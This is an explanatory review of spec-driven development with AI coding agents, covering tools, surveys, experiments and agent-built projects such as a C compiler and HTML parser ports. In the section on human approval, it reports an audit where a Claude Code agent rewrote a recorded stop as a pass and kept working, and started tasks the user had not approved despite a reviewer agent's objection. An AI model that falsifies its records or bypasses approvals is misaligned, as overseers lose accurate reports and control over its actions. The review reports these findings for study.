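If a developer changes the number directly in the code, however, the main specification becomes wrong, and merging the documents won't reveal the error. An optional command, `/opsx:verify`, has the agent compare the code with the documents, but this gives only a model's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a test result.

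Tessl set out to make the specification the source for the code. *Tessl launches spec-driven framework and registry to make AI coding agents reliable* (Maple, 2025) shows the specification of a small maths library. A `@generate` line names the code file to produce, a `@test` link connects a capability to its test, and a code block fixes the names and types of the public functions. In the version that Böckeler tried, each specification produced one code file with a do-not-edit comment. When she generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed, and she had to keep adding detail to the specification to make them more repeatable.

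Tessl has since dropped this approach. According to the page for Debois's talk *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams*, the company paused the framework in 2025 and removed it from its command-line tool to concentrate on its registry of reusable instructions for agents. This product decision doesn't show that spec-as-source can't work, but none of the four tools now works that way. Tessl's *Spec-Driven Development Tile* is a set of instructions for another agent to interview the user, write a specification and wait for approval before coding. According to its description, it needs no special commands, annotations or framework.

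Tessl's specifications still link to tests. An example in its *Spec Format* specifies a calculator that works "to two digits of precision" and links to a test file. The phrase is ambiguous because 100 divided by 3 is 33 to two significant digits and 33.33 to two decimal places, so a reader would have to open the test to find out which is meant. The link shows only that somebody associated a test with the requirement. In Tessl's current workflow, people have to keep the requirement and the test in agreement manually.

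### Earlier specification-first methods

Programmers tied specifications to code long before coding agents existed. In design by contract, which Meyer set out in a 1992 article, a programmer attaches conditions to a function that must hold before and after each call. For the function that sets a new password, the condition before the call is that the link is unused and at most 30 minutes old, and the condition after it is that the new password works and the link no longer does. The program can check both conditions every time it runs. In 2004 Ostroff, Makalsky and Paige combined such contracts with tests under the name "agile specification-driven development".

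Behaviour-driven development made specifications readable to people who don't program. Teams write scenarios like the one about Ana, and tools such as Cucumber run them against the application. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) presents this as a typical spec-anchored practice, because a scenario fails when the code no longer matches it. Programmers traditionally had to write the code that connects each sentence of a scenario to the application, but an agent can now write it.

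Model-driven development is the closest forerunner of spec-as-source. Developers describe a system in diagrams or a small special-purpose language, and a generator turns the description into code. Böckeler, who worked on such projects early in her career, writes that the method never became popular for business applications because it added too much overhead and sat at an awkward level of abstraction. It succeeded in narrower fields. Piskala gives the example of the car industry, where engineers build control algorithms in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand.

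Agents accept ordinary prose, so, as Agarwal and colleagues note, people can now draft a specification in minutes without a formal notation or a purpose-built generator. But with the strict notations, an editor could help the author write a complete and consistent model. Kiro's requirements analysis tries to provide similar help for prose.

### Böckeler's objections and the tool makers' answers

Böckeler often writes a specification herself before giving work to an agent, so she objects more to the tools than to the idea of writing a specification first. She tried the tools on only a few tasks, and they have changed since then.

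Her most practical complaint was the amount of text. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced many long, repetitive files, and she would rather have reviewed code. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with an ordinary agent in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output. When GitHub launched Spec Kit, it acknowledged that "reading walls of text can be tedious" and asked users for ideas.

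The tools now offer lighter routes. Kiro's *Feature Specs* directs users to a separate workflow for bugs. There, the agent states when the bug occurs and what probably causes it, and the user reviews this before the agent writes any code. The tests must then fail on the unfixed code as the explanation predicts, or the agent must look for another cause. Kiro's Quick Spec option writes all three files without stopping for approval. OpenSpec has no fixed phases, and its makers call Spec Kit "thorough but heavyweight". GitHub now lists 91 community extensions and 18 presets for Spec Kit, some of which replace its process entirely.

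Lighter routes skip some of the review that the specification was supposed to make possible. With Quick Spec, a wrong requirement can reach the task list before anyone has read it. For such cases, Kiro recommends its requirements analysis, which restores some of the review through questions.

Böckeler also saw agents ignore the documents. During planning, Spec Kit's research step described classes that already existed in her code. The agent later mistook these notes for a specification and built the classes again. At other times it went too far in following a rule in the constitution. A month before her review, Podjarny (2025) argued in *How Tessl's Products Pioneer Spec-Driven Development* that specifications only guide an agent and that people need tests to verify its work. Tests can check observable behaviour, but code with duplicate classes can pass every such test, so someone still has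 to read the code.

She was also unsure when to leave technical details out of a specification. GitHub considers separating the stable "what" from the flexible "how" to be the method's main benefit. The hashed link shows why the two are hard to separate, since it is a technical detail to a user but a requirement to whoever is responsible for security.

Böckeler trusts small steps more than a long design made in advance. An example from Amazon gives some support to both views. In *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, Brooker describes building the puzzle game Towers of Hanoi. The finished game's Auto Solve button started a new game instead of solving the current one. Brooker added two lines to `requirements.md`, and Kiro changed the code to match. Brooker argues that the correction is now on record, whereas later changes could easily have undone a request made only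 in chat. However, it took playing the finished game to discover that the requirement was missing.

Her broadest worry is that spec-as-source, and perhaps even spec-anchored development, could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models. Brooker is more hopeful about describing results instead of steps, and cites its success in the database language SQL, where a programmer describes the data they want and the database works out how to fetch it. But SQL has an exact meaning, whereas two agents could follow the same four sentences faithfully and build password resets that behave differently.

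## Do written specifications improve what agents build?

Böckeler tried three tools on a few tasks, and most other claims about spec-driven development (SDD) come from the tools' makers. The broadest study of how people use SDD is by Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released SDD tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also compiled SpecMine, a public collection of 470,795 specification files from GitHub. They sampled 266 repositories from this collection and a separate search for Kiro's files. Each repository had at least ten stars and ten commits (recorded sets of changes) to its specifications.

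The study doesn't measure whether programs built from specifications work better than others. It uses repositories to find out what people write and keep, and interviews and Reddit posts to find out what they think they gain from it.

### What people write and who reads it

Most tool makers in the interviews said that a specification should describe what to build and leave out how to build it, but most users included both. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge 1,000 specifications from the sample and estimated that 77.6% contain implementation detail. In 58.2%, the detail fills a section or more. Users said they added it where they didn't trust the agent with a hard task, or where the agent lacked information, such as how an internal system works. But three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library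 versions. These names can go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the program's behaviour doesn't change.

The sample also gives some indication of how people maintain and review specifications.

| Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 81.5% of specification files have a single recorded commit | The count misses edits made before a file moved, and OpenSpec moves the files of every completed change |
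| 98.3% of files with a recorded history have a single author | Other people may have read or discussed the file |
| 68.5% of inline comments on specifications come from bots | Teams may review elsewhere, and 210 of the 266 repositories have no such comments at all |

OpenSpec produced 78.4% of the files in the sample, so the 81.5% figure probably reflects how OpenSpec organizes its files more than neglect. Among OpenSpec's archived changes, which nobody needs to edit again, 95.4% have only one commit, compared with 47.4% of its main specifications, which teams should keep current.

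Agents drafted nearly all of the specifications that interview participants used. Seven of the 21 participants read their specifications in full, seven read them partially, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Half of the tool makers read them in full, compared with three of the 13 users. Participants who read only part of a specification skip some of the review that SDD is meant to make possible.

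### What users report

Of the 21 participants, 18 said specifications made agents more reliable. Users described less debugging and rework, and longer tasks that needed less supervision. However, they had adopted SDD while the models were also improving, so they couldn't separate the two effects. One participant put the gain down largely to "models becoming so much better". Another thought prompting the agent directly worked better than giving it a detailed plan.

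Reddit users were more sceptical. One team that compared SDD with direct prompting wrote that SDD used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is a single self-reported comparison, and failing to prove a benefit doesn't rule one out. The token cost is easier to believe, because 14 of the interviewees also raised the price of tokens or models. Seven said that SDD saved tokens or rework later.

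Most practitioners therefore used SDD selectively, skipping it for small changes, bug fixes and one-off scripts. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the sample describe new features.

### When the code and the specification disagree

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code can come to differ from its specification. In *implementation drift*, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. In *spec decay*, the code changes later and nobody updates the specification. Suppose a specification requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. This is implementation drift if the agent misread or ignored the requirement, and spec decay if the team later decided on 60 minutes and forgot to update the specification.

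Drift and decay leave the files looking the same. In either case, a test derived from the specification would fail and one derived from the code would pass. Someone who knows what the team wants has to decide whether to change the code, which fixes drift, or the specification, which fixes decay. The version history helps only if the person who introduced the 60 recorded why.

Eight interviewees described drift and seven described decay. Experiments suggest that both are real problems. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a benchmark called ANCHOR, which gives agents explicit constraints, such as which files to change and in what order to work. The best system obeyed 70.1% of the constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every item on the checklist. The paper also cites Xu and Wu's experiment on out-of-date instruction files. In 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex, 90.1%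 of the agents' choices followed the old file instead of the existing code, unless a further instruction corrected this. Those files contained standing instructions rather than specifications, but an agent that reads a decayed specification might well restore the 30-minute limit.

An agent can check for such mismatches, but one tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command for doing this worked only about half the time.

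InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small experiment on whether a specification helps people find implementation drift. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-generated banking services. For one service, they had an approved specification with 20 named rules (for example, a failed transfer must leave both accounts unchanged). For the other, they had only a list of available operations.

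| Average per review | With specification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings linked to a named rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |

The specification didn't help the reviewers find more faults, though a test with five people could easily miss a moderate effect. When the experiment was repeated with 90 reviews by language models, the specification again made no difference to the share of faults found. The second row is nearly true by definition, since nobody can cite a rule they haven't seen. Linking findings to rules still has some value, because reviewers without the specification often couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended, and an approved rule settles that.

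Banking may also be an unusually easy subject for reviewers who lack a specification. Most programmers know that a transfer shouldn't create money, but nobody could tell from the code alone that a session should last 30 minutes.

### Human approval of acceptance criteria

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else, because an agent can carry one misunderstanding into its specification, code and tests. For the login session, a criterion could be "Given a session that began 31 minutes ago, when the user opens a page, then the system asks for a password." Anyone who approves this criterion has chosen a 30-minute limit over a 60-minute one without needing to read any code.

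The interviews offer some support for this advice. Two of the eleven participants who set acceptance criteria, defined tests or reviewed the agent's tests described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The sample is small, and people with simpler projects may find it easier both to state criteria and to verify the result. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing the advice directly by comparing the defects that tests miss when people write the criteria, when people only review them, and when nobody reviews them.

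The agent also has to keep to what the user approved. Abdo and Brom examined this in a November 2026 audit of their own workflow for Claude Code. In that workflow, the user approves each document before the next stage begins, and a reviewer agent checks it against a list of defects. A main agent then passes each task to an executor agent, which may change only the files named in that task. After each block of tasks, the main agent looks for changes that were not declared in any task, and it is supposed to stop if it finds any.

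The audit covers nine pieces of work, which Abdo and Brom call features. Five were books or research documents, including the paper itself. The reviewer agent reported at least one defect serious enough to block progress in the first version of each of the four specifications it examined. Its most common complaints about specifications were technical claims without proof (15 mentions) and subjective acceptance criteria (11). Nobody checked how many of these complaints were justified.

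The main agent checked for undeclared changes 247 times and flagged 11. Six came from software that synchronised the folder with cloud storage, and only one came from the executor agent. Work stopped in four cases, three of them because of the synchronisation software. In another case, the main agent recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script altered the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the main agent kept working.

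The main agent also bypassed an approval. It had asked whether to replace some figures in a book and took an ambiguous reply as consent. It then added four tasks to a list that the user had already approved. The reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started them within two minutes. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

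These records can't show how much the workflow helped, because Abdo and Brom didn't compare it with work done without it. They also designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. But the audit does show that an agent can override an approval rule that exists only as an instruction. They cite a similar result from another experiment, in which a limit of 30 rounds on a loop of agents was stated only in the prompt and one loop reached 67.

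### Do better specifications go with better code?

In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as whether the requirements are unambiguous and whether someone can check them, with up to three points for each. They then statistically compared the highest- and lowest-scoring repositories, using the commit history and SonarQube, a tool that looks for likely faults without running the code.

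| Median | Lowest-scoring third | Middle third | Highest-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Likely vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Branching complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The difference in bug fixes is large, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the code had fewer bugs. The measure counts commits whose messages begin with words such as "fix", so it depends on how a team labels its work, and a project that adds many features will have a lower share of fixes. The density of likely bugs was almost the same in the top and bottom groups. Across all the repositories, the correlation between specification score and bug-fix share was −0.21, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation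 in rank.

The last row suggests another explanation, since projects with four times as many contributors probably differ in many other ways, including how carefully they review code. Claudino and colleagues point out that larger projects may also invest more in their specifications, so the causation could be reversed. Every repository in the study used specifications to guide agents, so the study compares better specifications with worse ones and can't show what happens without one.

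The study also included interviews with 15 practitioners, and a majority endorsed each of its 40 recommended writing practices. One practitioner described a team that writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Such advice is easy to follow, but the endorsements don't show whether it improves what agents build.

Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) is much larger, covering 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the change's description. Many teams linked issues to their changes long before coding agents existed, so this definition is much broader than the use of Kiro or Spec Kit. Such a study can show whether changes with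 more written context tend to have fewer defects, but it can't isolate the effect of giving an agent a specification, because careful developers may both write more and make fewer mistakes.

### Why would a specification help?

If the users are right that their agents became more reliable, the document may have helped the agents. Alternatively, the users may have given better instructions after working out what they wanted, in which case the document itself could be unnecessary. Or the improvement may have come entirely from newer models.

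Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of a written specification comes from clarifying the goal. Some interviewees said that writing one made their intentions clearer, and others realized from reading the agent's draft what they had not yet decided. The participant who preferred direct prompting also reported clearer thinking. If this explanation is right, anything that makes people plan first should work equally well, including the planning modes already built into coding agents.

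They propose an experiment with three conditions to separate the explanations:

| Condition | The person has written down the goal | The agent has the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Specification provided | Yes | Yes |
| Specification withheld | Yes | No |
| No specification | No | No |

The difference between the top two rows would measure the value of the document to the agent, and the difference between the bottom two would measure the value of having written it. Repeating the same tasks with several versions of a model would show how much of the improvement comes from the model. The middle condition needs care, because a person who has just written a specification could type most of it into the prompt. People also can't forget a specification they have written, so each person would need a different task in each condition.

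Existing experiments hold the model fixed, so newer models can't explain the differences they find. However, a model or the researchers supply the specification, so these experiments don't measure the benefit of making a person think by writing one.

For small tasks, extra reasoning by the model seems to matter more than a written specification. InfoQ reports that two strong models succeeded on ten kinds of single-function task 59% of the time when simply asked to write the code, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases without writing a specification.

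On the larger banking service, writing the specification and the code in separate steps may have helped a weak model. It passed 23.8% of the checks when it wrote the code directly, and the same share when it wrote a specification and the code in response to one prompt. With separate steps, it passed 45%. This comparison had only four samples per method, and the separate steps also gave the model an extra pass at the problem. A strong model gained about two points from specifications, but it had little room to improve.

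*SpecFirst* (2026) also separates the two steps, for programs built from scratch. One agent explores the required behaviour and records it in a file, and another writes the program from that file. This produced larger programs and higher pass rates than direct coding with every model tested. The paper attributes the gain to more thorough exploration, which gave the second agent a more complete account of what to build. It argues that more computing time alone would not have produced the same gain.

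The content of the specification also matters. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an experiment with formal specifications, agents gained nothing from specifications they wrote themselves, but correct ones supplied by the researchers raised the share of issues resolved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Even a short statement can supply missing information. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but never did so when the prompt ended with a note on what was and wasn't allowed.

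A specification therefore seems most likely to help when it gives the agent facts or decisions it couldn't work out itself. For a small function with familiar requirements, asking the agent to consider the edge cases first may work just as well, and leaves no document to maintain.

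## Where do executable specifications work well?

For some software, other people have already written down thousands of facts about how it should behave, which an agent would otherwise have to guess. Every C compiler has to translate the same language, for example, and compiler developers have been collecting test programs for decades. In several of the largest projects that agents have completed, they wrote a new version of existing software and checked it against tests or a program that they hadn't written.

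### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in the Rust language in early 2026. Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with GCC (the standard open-source compiler), and could compile the Linux kernel.

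A short script ran Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and started a new session whenever one ended. The agent's instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Each session started with no memory of the earlier ones, so the agents left notes in progress files. They worked in one shared repository, and no agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another.

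Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, reasoning that agents with a flawed check would solve the wrong problem. This meant finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts that built open-source packages with the new compiler, and adding tests when the agents kept making the same kind of mistake. The test program printed only a few lines and sent the details to a log file, because long output uses up the limited amount of text a model can take in. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could notice when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents.

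Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration (automated checks that run on every change) and stricter rules to stop agents from adding changes that broke working code.

At first, 16 agents were easy to keep busy because each could take a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source project, such as the SQLite database, and tried to get it to compile. The Linux kernel was harder to divide, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

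Carlini got around this with a new test script that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the candidates each time would find it in ten builds. The script let agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed another search technique to find those.

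The test combined files compiled by GCC with files compiled by the compiler being tested, then checked whether the resulting kernel worked. Directly comparing the two compilers' output would have rejected good work, because two correct compilers can produce different machine code from the same file.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model use. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor: x86, ARM and RISC-V. It also compiled large programs such as SQLite, PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's demanding "torture" tests. Carlini also lists what it couldn't do:

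- On x86, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and GCC still had to compile that part. Claude's version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- Some projects didn't compile, and Carlini doesn't consider the compiler a drop-in replacement for a real one.
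- Its output was less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

The last of these is the clearest failure, because Carlini had asked for an optimizing compiler and made one agent responsible for efficient output. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something else.

### Programs that shouldn't compile

Zhao and colleagues later tested the compiler on the C compiler task in their benchmark, SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. Agents that attempted the task had a median gap of 55 points.

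| Held-out tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid programs that combine several language features | 88 |
| Valid programs from the GCC torture suite | 150 |
| Invalid programs that the compiler should reject | 61 |

The compiler failed 50 of the 299 tests, for a score of 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues put its pass rate on valid programs above 97%. If that figure covers all 238 valid programs, they account for at most seven of the failures, so the compiler accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs that it should have rejected. Without those 61 tests, its held-out score would be at least 97%, and the gap would almost disappear.

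The mistakes in these programs are basic. One passes three arguments to a function that takes two, another declares the same variable twice, and a third uses `break`, the command for leaving a loop, outside any loop. The compiler accepted all three. Zhao and colleagues explain that the torture suite checks whether correct programs give correct results, but not whether incorrect programs cause errors.

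The high score on valid programs also needs careful interpretation, because Carlini's agents had worked with the torture programs for two weeks. SpecBench normally hides those programs from the agents it tests. The 88 combinations are better evidence of how the compiler handles new valid programs.

The compiler's failure to reject these invalid programs looks like a real shortfall against Carlini's request. Carlini's most prominent aim was to compile Linux and other working projects, which don't contain mistakes like these, so someone who only wants to build finished software could use the compiler for years without noticing the gap. But Carlini also asked for compatibility with GCC, which rejects all of these programs, and people who are still writing their code rely on a compiler to point out mistakes. The C standard requires at least a warning for most of these mistakes, though it allows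 the compiler to continue afterwards.

The gap doesn't look like an exploit, though. Zhao and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, but they trace it to the structure of the test suite, and neither account contains evidence that the agents avoided the work on purpose. If someone had thought to test broken programs, they could easily have used GCC for the missing check, by giving one to both compilers and seeing whether both rejected it.

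The two accounts of the project don't fully agree.

| | Carlini | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "without active human intervention" | "continuous human supervision" |
| Size | 100,000 lines | 186,000 lines |
| GCC torture suite | 99% passed | All passed |
| Tests used in development | Several suites and many real projects | The torture suite alone |

Carlini planned to let the agents keep working after publication, so Zhao and colleagues may have tested a later, larger and better version. That wouldn't explain why the two accounts disagree about how closely people supervised the agents. This disagreement matters more, because Zhao and colleagues present the compiler as proof that careful human guidance still leaves a gap. If Carlini's description is right, the case supports only the narrower conclusion that a compiler written by mostly unattended agents, using tests a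 person designed, fell short where there were no tests.

### An expert reads the code

Lattner (2026) reviewed the compiler's code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner started LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and its C compiler, Clang. Lattner describes the code as a "competent textbook implementation", which a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The overall structure was sound and conventional, with many ideas recognisable from LLVM.

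However, Lattner thought some design choices were made to pass tests, where a human would have built something more general. Lattner expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this. SpecBench's results only partly support this expectation, since the compiler handled nearly all of the valid programs. But those were test programs, and users who report bugs will have tried all sorts of code.

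Lattner also had no doubt that the model had seen the source code of GCC and LLVM in training, and he thought large parts of the new compiler were in effect translations into Rust. The agents had no internet access while they worked, but the model could still use what it had already learned.

### Ports to another language

The HTML5 standard specifies exactly how a parser must read web pages, including broken ones, such as a page containing `<b><p></b></i>`. The html5lib-tests suite has thousands of these cases. In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes having agents write a Python parser against the suite over a couple of months of spare time. The parser passed less than 1% of the tests at first and eventually all of them. It was slow, so Stenström discarded it and had the agents start again, using html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust, as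 a guide. The new parser also went from under 1% to 100%. None of the other parsers that Stenström tried reached 90%, and the suite's own reference parser passed 88%.

Stenström then used the suite to decide what to delete, reasoning that if the tests covered everything important, any code that no test ran was unnecessary. Removing it cut one component from 786 lines to 453 and made the parser faster. Worried that too much had been removed, Stenström had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates random broken pages. The fuzzer crashed the parser, and the agent fixed each crash and added a test for it. It isn't clear whether the deletions caused the crashes, but the parser had passed all of the suite's thousands of tests without revealing them. The parser later processed 3 million generated pages without crashing, though this doesn't show that it interpreted them correctly.

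Because the suite isn't tied to one language, others could reuse it. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) needed 4.5 hours and little more than two prompts to produce a JavaScript version that passes 9,200 of the tests. Versions in OCaml and Swift followed within days. *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a comparison of parsing times in which JavaScript took 1.0 seconds, Swift 1.3, Python 4.2 and html5ever 0.3. A suite that checks only parsing results can't detect these differences in speed.

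Kling (2026) used a stricter check when porting part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser, from C++ to Rust. This part turns JavaScript source into bytecode, the simpler instructions that the engine runs. Kling required the Rust version's bytecode to match the C++ version's byte for byte. The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks with Claude Code and Codex, compared with an estimated several months by hand. Ladybird (2026) reports no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or on 12,461 tests of its own.

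Comparing bytecode can reveal a mistake even when the test program prints the right answer. Matching the bytecode also carries over any bugs in the C++ version, which is acceptable in a port because the aim is to change only the language. Kling directed the work closely with hundreds of small prompts, then had several models look for mistakes. Willison (2026) considers agents "much more of a safe bet" when their output can be compared with a trusted program's.

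The largest port so far may be the move of Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, from Zig to Rust. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 Claude instances wrote over a million lines in 11 days for roughly $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun, so these figures come from an interested party. But Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change. That is a good result for a port, and no test suite could have established it in advance.

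### Rebuilding a web framework in a week

In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how Cloudflare built vinext, a replacement for Next.js, Vercel's popular framework for building websites. Faulkner, an engineering manager, spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then assigned features to the agent one at a time. The agent wrote the code and tests for each feature and kept editing until the tests passed. The work took more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model use. Vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js 16 offers programmers, and had over 1,700 smaller tests and 380 that operate a browser.

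Some of those tests came directly from Next.js, which made them more authoritative than the agent's own tests. Faulkner still had to step in regularly because the agent would build things that seemed right but didn't match how Next.js behaves.

Cloudflare called vinext experimental, and security researchers soon found vulnerabilities in it. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Vercel disclosed seven within days, two of them critical, and that the security company Hacktron confirmed 24 findings. One of them could show a logged-in user's private data to everyone. Both companies had an interest in finding faults, but the faults were real. Hacktron's *vinext* explains that most of the tests checked whether features worked, while vulnerabilities tend to arise in interactions that nobody has written a test for. Next.js had gained some of its protections through years of fixing reported holes, and reimplementing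 its features did not reproduce those protections.

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

In all of these projects, a person chose the target and often corrected the agents. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, has no person in that role. An agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation, and check its work against visible tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, and counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

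In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) reports that agents got a perfect score at least once on 17 of the 25 programs and scored above 99% on four more. They had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best model at launch in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56%.

Gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, was one of the near misses. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7's attempt took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rarely used command, so gotree officially remains unsolved.

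*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a similar challenge with 200 programs. Agents could run the original program and read its documentation, but they couldn't see any tests. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. The best, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests for only 3% of the programs.

Part of the reason may be that the agents stopped too early. Each run could last six hours and 1,000 steps, but runs with Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 model calls and $3.81. Presumably the agent usually decided that it was finished. An agent with visible tests can see from the failures that it isn't. The comparison suggests that having a trusted program to check against isn't enough if the agent has to think of every check itself. It can't prove that the tests made the difference, because some of ProgramBench's targets are enormous and the two benchmarks run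 their agents differently.

### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | Existing tests | Trusted program | Human role | Reported time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Several compiler suites | GCC | Designed the tests | 2 weeks, $20,000 |
| JustHTML | html5lib-tests | html5ever, for the second version | Reviewed code, made design decisions | A couple of months, part-time |
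| LibJS port | test262 and Ladybird's own | The C++ version | Gave hundreds of small prompts | 2 weeks |
| vinext | Next.js's suite, in part | Next.js | Planned and corrected | 1 week, $1,100 |
| gotree in MirrorCode | Visible test cases | The original program | None during the run | 14 hours, $251 |

People rarely write about agents that failed, so a list of successes can't show which of these conditions are necessary. Faulkner thought vinext needed a well-documented target, a thorough test suite, a solid tool to build on, and a good enough model, all at the same time. The projects do give some idea of why each condition helps.

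A mature test suite written by other people can't contain the agent's own misunderstandings, and its writers have usually settled many of the awkward cases. It also took years of work, which the costs above don't include. The $20,000 for the compiler, for example, covers neither Carlini's time nor that of the people who wrote GCC's tests. A team without such a suite would have to write one before it could expect similar results.

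A trusted program can show the expected behavior for any input someone thinks to try, including inputs the test suite doesn't cover. In the Linux build, such a program also helped locate a fault after a test had shown that one existed.

Tests stay valid when requirements are stable. Stenström could discard a whole parser and start again because the correct treatment of a broken page hadn't changed, and programmers in three other languages could rely on the same answers. Requirements for a new product are less stable because people often learn what they want by using it, as Brooker did with the Towers of Hanoi game. Vinext is somewhere in between, because its tests describe Next.js 16 and Cloudflare will have to keep up as Next.js changes.

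The value of many independent failures has the most direct evidence, because Carlini's project lost them and then regained them. Its 16 agents could make progress together while each had its own failing test. On the kernel, they were no more useful than one agent until the project used GCC to split the work into separate bugs again.

The models also had an advantage on these projects that they may lack on new software, because they had probably seen the original code or something close to it. It is hard to say how much this helped. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original, which should make memorized code less useful. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of all three GPT models rose.

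## How much of what people want do tests leave out?

html5lib-tests was written to test any HTML parser, whereas developers on ordinary projects usually write a few tests to check one change. SWE-bench, which supplied the tasks for many of the experiments described so far, grades agents with tests of the second kind. Several groups have rechecked its grades, and their results give some idea of how far a passing patch can be from what people wanted.

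### From a merged change to a benchmark task

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

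For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass two sets of them. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but six tasks in ten have only one fail-to-pass test.

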